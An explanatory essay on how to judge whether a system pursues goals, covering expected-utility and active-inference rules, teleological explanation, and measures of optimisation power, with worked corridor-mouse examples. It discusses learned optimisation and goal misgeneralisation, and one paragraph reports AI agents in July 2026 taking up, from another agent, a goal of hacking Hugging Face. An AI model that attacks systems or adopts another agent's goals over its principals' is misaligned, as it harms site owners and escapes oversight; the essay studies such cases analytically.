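# Goal pursuit as the selection of future states: how to judge whether a system has a goal, and where the account fails

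## What it means to say that a system selects future states

On one influential account, a system pursues a goal when it acts so as to bring about some future states of the world rather than others. Decision theory, cybernetics and artificial intelligence each have their own version of this idea, and people apply it to animals, thermostats, chess programs, firms setting prices and AI agents that carry out long projects on a computer. The account is appealing partly because people can apply it without knowing what the system feels or what it is made of. But the phrase "acts so as to bring about" is loose enough to fit a thermostat and a chess program equally well, even though we should not expect the same things of both.

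### A mouse in a corridor

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) use a simple example in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. A mouse starts in the middle of a short corridor, with cheese at either the left or the right end, with equal chance. The mouse can see where the cheese is. It walks left or right, and the run ends. This mouse reaches the cheese in eight of ten runs, and we assume for the arithmetic that its long-run success rate is also 0.8.

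A *state* is the condition of the world at one moment, described by whichever variables the observer picks. Here those are the positions of the cheese and the mouse. An *outcome* is a later state considered as the result of what the mouse did, such as whether it has the cheese. The *trajectory* is the whole sequence from start to end. For example, the cheese is on the left and the mouse is in the middle, then the mouse walks right and goes hungry. The mouse's *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that gives its action in each situation. For example, it might walk towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2.

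A *utility function* puts a number on each outcome and so states a candidate goal. MacDermott and colleagues use +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Nobody found those numbers inside the mouse; they are a hypothesis about it. (Utilities can also go on whole trajectories, which matters where no end state explains the behaviour.)

The *baseline* is what would happen without the supposed goal pursuit. If it is a mouse that tosses a coin, its expected utility is 0, compared with 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 for the actual mouse and 1 for a perfect one. The choice of baseline matters a lot, because even the coin-tosser would seem to be after the cheese when compared with a sleeping mouse, which never reaches it. Ten runs are also weak evidence, since the coin-tosser reaches the cheese at least eight times in about one of every eighteen sets of ten runs.

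### Two rules for choosing an action

The formal core of the account is the rule of expected utility. For each action *a*, take every outcome *o*, multiply its probability given the action by its utility, and add up. Then choose the action with the largest sum:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

With the cheese on the left and a dry floor, walking left scores 1 and walking right scores −1, so a strict maximiser gets the cheese every time. The actual mouse gets it 8 times in 10. Either the mouse is an imperfect maximiser or the floor is slippery, since a perfect maximiser that slips one time in five would have the same record. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example, in which a mouse on ice ends up in the square it chose only 75% of the time.

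The formula's result also depends on whose probabilities go into it. Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives the example of a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the destination. The drone chose well according to its own *world model* (the information inside it about what would follow from its possible actions), but badly according to the real probabilities.

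Active inference, a theory that comes from neuroscience, has a different rule. In place of a utility function it has a preferred distribution *C*, which gives each outcome a probability. The agent chooses the action whose predicted outcomes come closest to that distribution, where "close" means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, give this form for an agent that can see which state it is in:

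$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,\ln\frac{P(o \mid a)}{C(o)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Now suppose that there are two actions and one outcome of interest, G. Action A leads to G with probability 0.9, action B with probability 0.6, and the preferred distribution puts 0.7 on G. Anything that maximises the chance of G takes A. The divergences are:

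- for A, 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.116
- for B, 0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023

So the active-inference rule takes B, which misses G four times in ten.

Da Costa and colleagues split the divergence into two terms, which shows where the disagreement comes from. It equals the expected surprise of the outcomes, which is the average of −ln *C*(*o*), minus the entropy of the predicted outcomes, which measures how spread out they are. ("Surprise" is a technical term here and implies no feeling.) Action A has the lower expected surprise, at 0.441 against 0.696 for B. But B's predicted outcomes are more spread out, with an entropy of 0.673 against 0.325 for A, and subtracting the entropies gives B the lower divergence.

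No utility function on G and its absence can reproduce the divergence rule's choices. If a third action leads to G with probability 0.7, the divergence rule ranks it above both A and B. But expected utility is a linear function of the probability of G, so an action whose probability lies between those of A and B can never be the unique best. The divergence rule violates independence, one of the four axioms about preferences between lotteries from which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives utility maximisation.

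The two rules do agree when the preference is lopsided enough. Da Costa and colleagues prove that as the preferred distribution piles up on the most rewarding states, the actions that minimise divergence also maximise expected reward, with entropy left to break ties. In the example the switch comes early, at a preferred probability of about 0.76; at 0.95 the divergences are 0.021 for A and 0.556 for B. (Over several steps there is a further condition. The standard scheme weighs all later courses of action, foolish ones included, and matches reward maximisation only when it plans one step ahead. A recursive version, which assumes sensible choices later on, matches over any finite number of steps.)

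The difference between the rules seems to be what the 0.7 means. If it expresses how strongly the agent favours G, A is the sensible choice, but if it is a target frequency, 0.9 is too high. An observer who writes "the system prefers G" has not yet specified which meaning applies.

### The utility view and the predictor view

Levine compares the two approaches as two views of an agent. In both, the agent has a world model, a policy, and a belief about the hidden state of the world, which it updates as observations come in. Together, the world model and the policy assign a probability to every possible trajectory.

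In the utility view, the agent updates its belief exactly, by Bayes's rule, and picks the policy with the highest expected utility. In the predictor view, it makes do with the best approximate belief from some manageable family, which is more realistic for an agent with limited computing power. Its goal is a distribution *g* over observations, and it picks the policy with the lowest *expected free energy*:

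$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln g(x_t)\right] \;-\; \sum_t I(z_t; x_t)$$

Here *x* is what the agent observes at each step, *z* is the hidden state, and *I* is the information that the observation should carry about the state. If a creature's goal distribution puts almost all its probability on a body temperature of 37°C, cold is improbable under that distribution, and the creature puts on a coat. Dropping the information term and defining utility as the sum of ln *g* gives the utility view again. Levine adds that any bounded utility on observations is ln *g* plus a constant, so the conversion loses nothing.

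The difference is therefore the information term. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2024) shows that the whole expression equals the divergence between predicted and preferred observations plus "ambiguity", the uncertainty about observations that would remain if the agent knew the state. When the agent sees the state directly, ambiguity is zero and only the divergence is left. This gives a second explanation of why B wins, which is that an agent learns more from watching a 60/40 event than a 90/10 event.

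The worked example is a T-shaped maze. A reward sits in the left or right arm, an agent that enters either arm has to stay there, and a cue elsewhere in the maze shows which arm has the reward. Visiting the cue takes the agent from a 50% chance of choosing correctly to certainty. In the predictor view, the visit has value immediately, while in the utility view it has value only because it helps the agent choose an arm afterwards. An observer who sees the agent go to the cue can't tell which view fits, but can tell that a detour isn't evidence against a goal.

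The mouse shows the same problem. Van Oostrum and colleagues describe agents that sample their actions with probability proportional to the exponential of minus the expected free energy. If such a mouse is on a dry floor and has a preferred probability of 0.8 for cheese, walking towards the cheese has a divergence of ln(1/0.8) and walking away has ln(1/0.2), so it samples these actions with probabilities of exactly 0.8 and 0.2. Three different mice can therefore have the same record: a perfect maximiser on a slippery floor, an imperfect maximiser on a dry one (the kind of model that MacDermott and colleagues use to score how well a goal predicts behaviour), and an active-inference mouse that never aimed to reach the cheese every time.

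Ngo (2026), in *On Goal-Models*, doubts that utility functions are the right form for goals. A utility function has to score every possible world, so it tends to depend on simple features. An architect with a cathedral in mind has a detailed picture of one ideal, but may have no sensible way to weigh a chance of one flawed cathedral against a chance of another. Ngo would treat the goal as a model of how the agent wants the world to be, but calls the idea inchoate. Still, it captures a point that the formulas miss, that an agent can steer toward a target without assigning a value to every outcome that falls short of it.

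### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes selection from control, and steering of that sort is control. *Selection* means comparing many options before settling on one. Demski's standard example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that constructs a candidate solution, gets a score for it and tries again, thousands of times. Only the final output matters. *Control* means acting once, in the world, as events unfold. A heat-seeking missile has only one flight, so every correction affects the outcome and changes what the missile can still do.

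By this standard, the phrase "selects future states" is slightly misleading. The mouse is a controller. It picks a step, left or right, and one future follows, so it never has both futures available to choose between. A system can compare futures only inside a model. A chess program does this by searching through many continuations, and then plays a move it cannot take back. Demski observes that the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it.

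The distinction also explains why baselines are troublesome. In a selection process, we can inspect the options and their scores, so we can compare the output with a random option. A controller takes only one path, so someone has to decide what it would have done otherwise, and the coin toss was one such decision.

It is unclear how sharply selection differs from control. Demski tries several definitions and finds trouble with each. Under one, control begins where earlier choices affect later ones. But a gambler choosing among slot machines seems to be exercising control, since every pull counts, even though the odds are the same each time. Demski suspects that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. A disagreement in the comments on Ngo's essay also suggests this. Ngo describes a school student who hopes to run a major company as selecting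 among plans, and a commenter replies that this is control because the student gets only one career. Both seem right, since the student imagines and compares many careers but lives only one.

### Three claims about a goal

Someone who says that a system is pursuing an outcome may be making any of three claims, each stronger than the last.

A system shows **tendency** if its behaviour is more likely than the baseline to produce the outcome. The mouse qualifies, at 0.8 against a baseline of 0.5. So does a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, an example from Kenton and colleagues.

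**Sensitivity.** The system's behaviour would change if the consequences of that behaviour changed. Kenton and colleagues define an agent this way. Suppose the mouse is on a floor that carries it in the opposite direction from its steps. If, after some runs, it starts stepping away from the cheese in order to reach it, it meets this condition. The mouse learned to do this from earlier runs, so the future doesn't have to act on the present. The rock fails the condition because it wouldn't grow to fit a wider pipe.

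A thermostat also fails the test. Levine says that if its output is wired to an air conditioner, it will cool the room it was meant to warm, and keep the air conditioner running as the temperature drops. But Kenton and colleagues point out that designers who knew about the air conditioner would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat *together with its design process* passes. The answer therefore depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Kenton and colleagues treat trained AI systems the same way. The training process counts as an agent, but the frozen policy it produces generally does not.

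On one definition, a system selects a future state when it contains a representation of that outcome and acts on it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, defend a demanding version, in which an optimiser searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an explicitly represented objective. A bottle cap is not an optimiser in this sense, because the search for a shape that would keep water in the bottle was done by a human and not by the cap. Behaviour alone cannot show whether a system meets this definition, because the definition depends on which algorithm the system runs.

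Demski thinks that requiring a system to search is too narrow, since a guided missile might track its target without searching, using a model and a fixed formula. Storing a target is not enough, though, because a thermostat does that and has no information about what a heater does. A reasonable middle position is that the system must represent the outcome as something its own actions lead to.

The stronger claims do not always imply the weaker ones. Levine's drone represents its destination and acts on that representation, but it misses the destination and will keep missing it if it receives no information about the error.

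The predictions someone can justify about an AI system depend on which claim they make about it. A claim of tendency supports predictions only for conditions like those already observed. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its record fits "reach doors" and "reach red things" equally well, and the difference shows only when someone puts it among blue doors and red objects that are not doors. A claim of sensitivity supports the prediction that if one route is blocked, the system will look for another, provided it can find out that the first is blocked. The earlier remark about frozen policies needs updating, because a language-model agent with fixed weights can read an error message and change its plan, so it may well adapt where a simpler trained policy fails. A claim of representation implies that there is something inside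 the system for an investigator to find, and perhaps to alter.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because each shows only how well a formal model fits a system. This is a strong objection to claims of tendency, because the observer supplies both the utility function and the baseline. It is a weaker objection to claims of sensitivity, because the observer still chooses the variables and the boundary but does not determine how the thermostat behaves after someone rewires it.

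Levine writes that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents "adopted the goal" of hacking the site Hugging Face, and that the goal came from another AI agent. The record of the attack is evidence of tendency. The investigators also had transcripts of the agents reasoning about how to carry it out, which are evidence, though not proof, of representation. To establish sensitivity, someone would have to change what a break-in achieves, let the agents learn of the change, and see whether they still attempt one.

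## How a future state can explain present behaviour

"The mouse walked left to get the cheese" explains a step by something that comes after it. Most explanations cite an earlier event, as when we say that a window broke because a stone hit it. So anyone who says that a system selects future states has to say what is present at the time of the action that explains it.

### The backward-causation objection

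Philosophers call explanations by ends or goals *teleological*, and the old objection to them has two parts. First, a cause cannot come after its effect, but the mouse eats the cheese only after it has walked. Second, in two runs out of ten the mouse never eats any cheese, so the supposed cause never exists, even though those walks seem to have the same explanation as the successful ones.

The objection is older than Spinoza, although Tugby (2024), in *Teleology*, reports a suggestion that it comes from him. Some four centuries earlier, Thomas Aquinas answered a version of it, which asked how an end could be a cause if it comes last. He replied that the end is achieved last but comes first in the agent's thoughts.

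Tugby thinks that unreached ends show the objection to be a misunderstanding. A knife has the function of cutting even if nobody ever cuts anything with it. In that case there is no future cutting to affect the knife, so someone who says what the knife is for must mean something else, at least partly a capacity that the knife has now. By the same reasoning, the mouse's failed walks show that we were never citing the actual eating of the cheese. This removes the worry about backward causation, but we still need to say what we were citing.

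Some philosophers would keep backward causation. Poręba (2024), in *From Teleology to Backward Causation*, claims that it is essential to any reading of teleology within a broadly deterministic framework. Philosophers also disagree about whether effects must follow their causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* contrasts Maudlin, who warns that we would have to abandon the picture of the past generating the future, with Evans, who holds that the known structure of reality doesn't preclude backward causation. But even if Evans is right, the mere possibility of backward causation doesn't explain the mouse's behaviour. What the mouse can perceive beforehand seems to explain it fully. If we hid the cheese and masked its smell, we would expect the success rate to fall from 0.8 to 0.5.

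John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan asked in 2006 what literal teleological causation would be. They point out that the idea looks less odd if a cause is whatever can follow "because" in the answer to a "why" question. For example, "because it seeks to stay alive" is a sensible answer to why a rabbit ran from a fox. A more literal version would be a basic law of nature under which things do whatever leads to some end, with no underlying mechanism. Unlike an ordinary mouse, a mouse governed by such a law might keep finding the cheese even when it had no information about where it was.

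### Conditioning on success

A record of successes can make it look as though the outcome had influenced the action. Suppose that a system either pushes or pulls a lever, with equal probability. Pushing succeeds with probability 0.9 and pulling with probability 0.3. In 100 runs we expect 50 pushes, of which 45 succeed, and 50 pulls, of which 15 succeed. So 45 of the 60 successes come from pushes:

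$$P(\text{push}\mid\text{success}) = \frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9 + 0.5\times 0.3} = 0.75$$

The system pushed in half of all its runs, and success did not make a push any more likely. Pushes are more common among the successful runs because we selected those runs by their outcome. If someone afterwards gave the prize to every run, the share of pushes among the prize-winners would drop to half, even though every push and pull had stayed the same. Anyone who judges an AI agent from its successful runs can be misled in this way, since even an agent that acts at random will seem to favour the actions that work.

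What would it take for success to raise the chance of the push? Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagines a device that would do it. His Outcome Pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If the user connects it to a coin, specifies heads and flips, the coin comes up heads. The user can also set a reset probability for each outcome. With 99% for heads and 1% for tails, the odds go from 1:1 to 99:1 in favour of tails. (In the story no reset ever takes place, because a future that contains one is inconsistent.)

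When we connect the lever to a pump that accepts only successful outcomes, the system actually pushes 75% of the time. When we disconnect the pump, the rate returns to 50%. A rule about what may happen later changes what happens earlier, so this is literally the selection of future states.

A system without a time machine has to work from predictions. If it calculated the 0.75 in advance and pushed with that probability, it would push as often as the pump does. But it would succeed with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75, while the pump succeeds every time.

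| | Share of pushes | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|
| The system alone, all runs | 50% | 60% |
| The system alone, successful runs only | 75% | 100% |
| The system connected to the pump | 75% | 100% |
| An agent that pushes with probability 0.75 | 75% | 75% |
| An agent that always pushes | 100% | 90% |

The second and third rows are identical, so an observer who sees only the successes can't tell a filtered record from a time machine.

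Yudkowsky invented the pump to show how much of human values a simple wish leaves out, and he has since stressed that the example is not about AI. In his story, a user whose mother is in a burning building asks the pump to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The story also shows that a device could select outcomes without having a plan for reaching them, since the pump has the target in its settings but no model of explosions.

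For the same reason, a false belief can't mislead the pump. The delivery drone in Levine's example left a pizza in traffic because its map was wrong. A pump set to "pizza at the right door" might get the pizza there in some dreadful way, but a bad map would not make it send the pizza to the highway. When a system's mistakes match the mistakes in its information, as the drone's do, that is good evidence that the information, rather than the actual outcome, explains its behaviour.

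### A present representation of the outcome

Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" gives a modern version of Aquinas's reply. On this account, someone acts for a reason when a desire for some outcome, together with a belief that the act will promote it, causes the act. The desire and belief exist before the act, whether or not the outcome ever occurs, so the account answers both parts of the objection. Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, uses the term *causalism* for the general view that explanations of intentional action are both causal and teleological.

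One problem is that the view applies only to things that have representations. People have them, but it is unclear whether a bacterium swimming towards food represents anything. Davidson himself raised a second problem in a later paper, "Freedom to Act" (1973). A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen and the man falls. The climber's desire and belief caused the outcome he wanted, but he didn't let go on purpose.

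Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. The same thing could happen in software. Suppose an AI agent intends to delete a folder after backing it up, and writes the delete command in its notes as a reminder. A faulty script reads the notes and runs the command at once. The agent's representation of the deletion caused the deletion, but the agent did not carry out its plan.

Davidson answered that the desire and belief must cause the act *in the right way*, and he doubted that anyone could spell out what that way is. One possible repair is to ask what would have happened if the means had been different. If the rope had run through a lock, a climber who meant to drop the other man would have undone it, whereas one whose hands merely trembled would not have. This deals with the original case, though perhaps not with every variant. A bystander might know the climber's wish and be ready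 to startle him in whatever way would make the other man fall. The fall would then depend on the climber's wish and on which means would work, but only because the bystander was adjusting the means.

Another response is to stop trying to define "in order to" in causal terms. *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism* discusses a proposal on which a person does something intentionally if and only if they do it in order to achieve something. The climber did not loosen his hands in order to achieve anything, so the proposal correctly implies that he did not loosen them intentionally. But Davidson would say that what makes an "in order to" claim true is that beliefs and desires cause the act in the right way, which brings back the problem of specifying the right way.

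### The loop in "Saving Time"

A version of this puzzle arises in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents. In *Saving Time* (2021), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scott Garrabrant defines agency, in short, as time travel. An agent models the consequences of its actions and chooses on that basis, so in a sense the consequence causes the action. But the action also causes the consequence, so the causation forms a loop.

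For a mouse this may look like wordplay, but other cases are harder to dismiss. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box and leave a second one, which holds a smaller sum. The predictor fills the boxes before you choose, yet your choice can seem to come first. In Garrabrant's other example, two programs can read each other's code and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will, so each program's cooperation seems to cause the other's.

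His hope is to unroll the loop by separating a coarse, abstract version of a thing from the detailed version. For an agent that acts on consequences, the order would be:

abstract model of the consequence → choice → physical consequence

In Newcomb's problem, an abstract model of your action exists before the predictor fills the boxes. Likewise, an abstract proof that the two programs will cooperate exists before either one runs.

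Garrabrant does not claim to know how to make this precise. He thinks our best theory of causation is Judea Pearl's, which draws arrows from causes to effects. Suppose that one variable gives the final position of every crumb of cheese, and another says only whether the mouse ate the cheese. The detailed variable determines the coarse one, so the natural arrow runs from detailed to coarse, but Garrabrant needs the coarse variable to come first. If we draw it first, we can add a second copy of it after the detailed variable, and nothing in the theory stops us from swapping the copies. He wrote the essay as a preamble to *finite factored sets*, a framework he was about to introduce.

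In ordinary goal pursuit, such as the mouse's walk to the cheese, the expectation can be wrong, so the actual outcome doesn't determine it. We can therefore draw the expectation as a separate variable that comes before the walk, and the diagram has no loop. On this reading "time travel" is a figure of speech, and the explanation is the same as Davidson's. This is harder to do for the two programs. A valid proof that a program will cooperate can't be wrong in the way the mouse's expectation can, so we can't as easily treat it as a separate variable that merely happens to match the result.

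### What acts of that kind tend to produce

Charles Taylor's *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964) explains an act without requiring a representation. The act occurs because, in the circumstances, it is what the goal requires. Larry Wright's *Teleological Explanations* (1976) turns a similar thought into a two-part formula. A system does B for the sake of G when:

1. B tends to bring about G, and
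2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

The formula resembles Wright's 1973 definition of a function, which Tugby quotes. Wright defines Z as the function of X when X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X being there.

The second condition rules out lucky accidents. A mouse with a bad leg that always drifts left will do well in a corridor where the cheese is always on the left, but it doesn't drift left *because* that leads to cheese. When a mouse does go left for that reason, the present fact that walking left tends to lead to the cheese explains its behaviour. This remains true even when the mouse slips and never gets there, so the explanation also works for goals that aren't reached.

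Some mechanism must connect a fact about what tends to happen to the movement of a mouse's legs. It might be a representation of the cheese, or a habit that earlier successes produced. Wright's formula seems to describe what these mechanisms have in common, so someone who accepts it will still want to know which one is at work.

The formula is also very broad. Koons (1998), who defines teleology along lines suggested by Taylor and Wright, counts it as an advantage that the definition is not limited to things with an evolutionary history. But the formula also seems to cover forest fires, which *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) mentions among the nonliving cases that philosophers have discussed. A fire heats the wood ahead of it, which tends to keep the fire going, and it is still heating wood because its earlier heating kept it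 going. By the formula, then, the fire heats the wood for the sake of staying alight.

Whether a fire heats wood because doing so keeps it alight depends on how strictly we read "because". Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, reads it in a way that would exclude the fire. On this reading, if the system's goal, or what the goal required, had been different, the system would have changed its act to suit. A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns whichever way the gazelle jumps, but a fire would go on heating the wood even if cooling the wood were what kept it alight.

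Fulda argues that the act really does depend on the goal, but not causally. The cheetah causes its own turn, and the goal makes that turn the one the situation requires. This dependence is close to the sensitivity described in the previous section, and it too holds only as far as the animal's information allows. A cheetah that doesn't notice the gazelle turning will carry straight on, an exception Fulda covers with "other things being equal".

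### Past selection

In the push-and-pull example, selection can change how systems behave, whereas looking only at the successes in a single record could not. Suppose that each system inherits a fixed disposition to push or to pull, that the two kinds start out equally common, and that only systems that succeed leave copies. Pushers then outnumber pullers by 3 to 1 after one round, 9 to 1 after two, and 243 to 1 after five. Pushing becomes more common because successful systems leave copies that act in later rounds, so every cause comes before its effect.

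So a system pushes today because pushes in the past led to success. Evolution works like this, and training has a comparable effect when it strengthens the dispositions that led to reward. On this account, neither the future outcome nor a representation of it has to exist. The account also explains what malfunction is. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts beat, so a heart that doesn't beat is failing at what hearts are for.

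Selection preserves a disposition, though, which may not produce the old outcome in new surroundings. Some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets and panes of glass, apparently because they mistake these surfaces for water. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an artificial counterpart, an agent trained in mazes where every door was red. Past selection explains why the disposition is there, but doesn't guarantee that the system will get the outcome now, or try another route if it fails.

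The account also ties goals to history, which some philosophers dislike. Tugby discusses sea turtles, which dig holes for their eggs with their flippers. Digging seems to be a function of the flippers now, whether or not it played any part in their evolution. A whale's pelvis, by contrast, may no longer do what evolution selected it for. Tugby follows Justin Garson in separating two questions, "Why is it there?" and "What does it do?", and selection answers the first. Someone who has downloaded an AI model without its training records can study what it does, but this account would not let them say what any of its dispositions are for. If someone had typed in the same weights by luck, the resulting network would have no goals, even though it would behave in the same way.

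### Prediction without a named cause

Daniel Dennett's approach does not look for a special kind of cause. He distinguished three *stances*, or policies for predicting what a system will do, and illustrated them with a chess computer. From the physical stance, we calculate what its circuits will do from their physical state. From the design stance, we rely on what its program is supposed to do. From the intentional stance, we treat it as something that wants to win and knows the rules, and predict that it will make a good move. The intentional stance is by far the easiest for an opponent to use.

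On this view, we can ascribe a goal to a system because doing so helps us predict and explain its behaviour. As Bourrat and Barron describe it, this usefulness does not commit us to purposes intrinsic to the system. This answers the objection that explaining behaviour by a future state requires the future to cause the present, since a chess player who predicts checkmate in four moves isn't claiming that the checkmate causes anything.

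A drawback of Dennett's approach is that a goal can predict behaviour well without explaining why the prediction works. In the corridor, "It wants the cheese" predicts the perfect maximiser on a slippery floor and the active-inference mouse equally well, but it doesn't show that drying the floor would improve only the maximiser's record. Formal measures of how well a goal predicts behaviour, such as MacDermott and colleagues', have the same limitation. Dennett's approach is reasonable for someone who only needs to predict a system under familiar conditions, but someone who plans to retrain the system or put it somewhere new needs to know more about what causes its behaviour.

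### Does agency explain anything in biology?

Some biologists and philosophers hold that every organism, down to single cells, is an agent that pursues goals, and that biology needs this idea to explain development and evolution. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, reply that goal-directedness needs explaining and does not itself explain anything. They argue that natural selection explains why organisms have goal-directed behaviour and that mechanisms explain how it works. In their view, agency adds no further explanation outside human cognition, and perhaps that of a few other animals with complex nervous systems.

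Their example is a healing wound. Suppose someone says that the wound closed because the organism was pursuing the goal of healing. Nobody can measure that goal separately from the healing, so the explanation seems circular. We also can't use it to predict when healing will go wrong, as it does in tumours. Signalling molecules and feedback can explain how the body detects the wound, stops the bleeding and rebuilds the tissue, and they give an experimenter something to change.

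DiFrisco and Gawne say much the same about apparent choices. The bacterium *E. coli* switches from digesting glucose to lactose when lactose is present and glucose is low. We can explain this without calling it a decision, by saying that the system has two stable states and that the levels of the two sugars determine which one it settles in. Some chemical reactions and heated fluids also switch between stable patterns, and we don't say that they choose. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that DiFrisco also worries that "agency" gets its meaning from how people talk about each other's intentions and deliberation, and that it's unclear how to apply the word to things that don't have these.

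Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, thinks this attacks a position many defenders of agency don't hold. In his view, agency is a real phenomenon that has mechanisms and doesn't compete with them, just as photosynthesis doesn't compete with the absorption of light by molecules. He also argues that natural selection explains less than DiFrisco and Gawne suppose. Foxes chase hares because evolution disposed them to, but this doesn't explain when a hare will swerve, or whether a fox with cubs will bother with the chase. Answering those questions requires knowing how the animal weighs its hunger, its surroundings and its other goals at the time.

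Ball seems right that a thing can both need an explanation and provide one. Evolution explains why animals get hungry, and hunger still explains why this fox is hunting tonight. But hunger is a good explanation because we can detect it without relying on the hunting itself, for instance by finding out when the fox last ate. So DiFrisco and Gawne are still right to demand some evidence of the goal besides the outcome, and Ball himself calls this a good point.

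Fulda's account partly meets the demand. If we work out the cheetah's goal from a few chases and use it to predict how the cheetah will respond to an unfamiliar turn, the explanation isn't circular, because the prediction could fail. This works less well for the wound, because the prediction that it will do whatever healing requires is false in exactly the cases that worry doctors. *Mind Everywhere*, Part Two (2026), the second half of a defence of a broad notion of goals, makes a more practical claim. It accepts that causal roles may be enough to explain homeostasis, and natural selection enough to explain many adaptations, but argues that such approaches cannot adequately explain or extend certain experiments. This is the right kind of claim, because people can check whether talk of goals leads to experiments that biologists would not otherwise have thought of.

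Bourrat and Barron take a middle position by asking two separate questions, one of which is whether the system is a candidate for having goals at all. As a rough test, they imagine moving the system to a random place in its normal environment and ask whether it could still maintain itself and reproduce. A beehive passes, but a single human gene fails because it can't copy itself without machinery that has to be in the right place around it. They don't claim that passing proves a system has a goal.

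Their other question, which doesn't depend on the first, is whether an explanation in terms of goals is useful. Such explanations are shorter than a full account of the mechanism and need less computation. They can also suggest what a part might be for, but they can leave out details that matter. For example, a doctor who is told "the wound is healing" knows roughly what to expect over the next week. If it hasn't closed by then, the doctor will need to know about the signalling molecules.

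## Measuring how far a system narrows down what happens

We can measure how strongly a system tends toward some outcomes without knowing what goes on inside it. We need only a ranking of the outcomes and a baseline, although the result depends heavily on how we choose them.

### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, asks how small a target the system hit. The calculation has three steps:

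1. Rank the possible outcomes by the goal under test.
2. Find the baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as the one that occurred.
3. Take the base-two logarithm of the inverse of that probability.

$$\text{OP}(x) = \log_2 \frac{1}{P_{\text{baseline}}(\text{at least as good as } x)}$$

The narrowing is measured in bits, and each extra bit means a target half as large. The *Optimization* entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki gives the example of a result so good that matching it would take a million random tries, which comes to 19.9 bits.

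For the mouse, the outcome is the number of successes in ten runs and the baseline is the coin-tosser. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of successes and failures, 45 contain exactly eight successes, 10 contain nine and 1 contains ten, so the coin-tosser's chance of doing at least as well as the mouse is 56/1024. The mouse's score is log₂(1024/56), or about 4.2 bits. A mouse that succeeded every time would score 10 bits.

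Even a system with no goal scores above zero on average, because chance can raise the score but can't push it below zero. The coin-tosser averages about 1.1 bits over ten runs.

A high score isn't necessarily strong evidence for a goal, either. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that the score uses the chance of doing *at least* this well, whereas evidence depends on how likely the actual result is under each hypothesis. Eight successes in ten runs score 4.2 bits whichever alternative we compare with the coin-tosser. Exactly eight successes are about seven times as likely from a mouse with a success rate of 0.8 as from the coin-tosser. But if the only alternative is a mouse that succeeds 99 times in 100, the coin-tosser is about eleven times as likely to produce that result, because such a mouse would hardly ever miss twice in ten runs.

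The measure also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. For example, a mouse might get a whole cheese (worth 10), most of a cheese (worth 9) or nothing (worth 0), with each equally likely under the baseline. A mouse that always gets most of a cheese scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. One that gets the whole cheese half the time and nothing otherwise averages 0.79 bits, although its expected utility is 5 rather than 9. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) looks for a version that takes these differences into account but doesn't settle on one. One candidate measures utility from the worst outcome upwards, so adding a worse outcome to the list changes the score, even if that outcome can't happen.

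The score also doesn't depend on how long the system took. *Optimization*, a glossary page by the agent foundations research group Dovetail, uses "power" only for bits per unit of time, by analogy with physics.

### Expected utility as description length

Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, shows that for any utility function there is a model under which maximising expected utility amounts to minimising the expected number of bits needed to record what happens. The model *M* gives each outcome a probability, and the most efficient code for that model gives shorter labels to likelier outcomes, using −log₂ *M*(*x*) bits for outcome *x*.

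With a finite list of outcomes, the proof takes a few lines. Build the model from the utility function:

$$M(x) = \frac{2^{U(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y 2^{U(y)}$$

Dividing by *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now take the logarithm, change the sign, and average over the outcomes of an action *a*:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 M(x) \mid a\right] = \log_2 Z - \mathbb{E}\left[U(x) \mid a\right]$$

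Since *Z* is the same for every action, the action with the highest expected utility is also the one with the shortest expected record.

For the mouse, utilities of +1 and −1 give weights of 2 and 0.5, so the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to cheese and 0.2 to no cheese. Recording a success takes 0.32 bits and recording a failure takes 2.32. The average is 1.32 bits per run for the coin-tosser, 0.72 for the actual mouse and 0.32 for a perfect one. Compared with the coin-tosser, the actual mouse saves 0.6 bits per run and the perfect mouse saves 1, which match their expected utilities from the first section.

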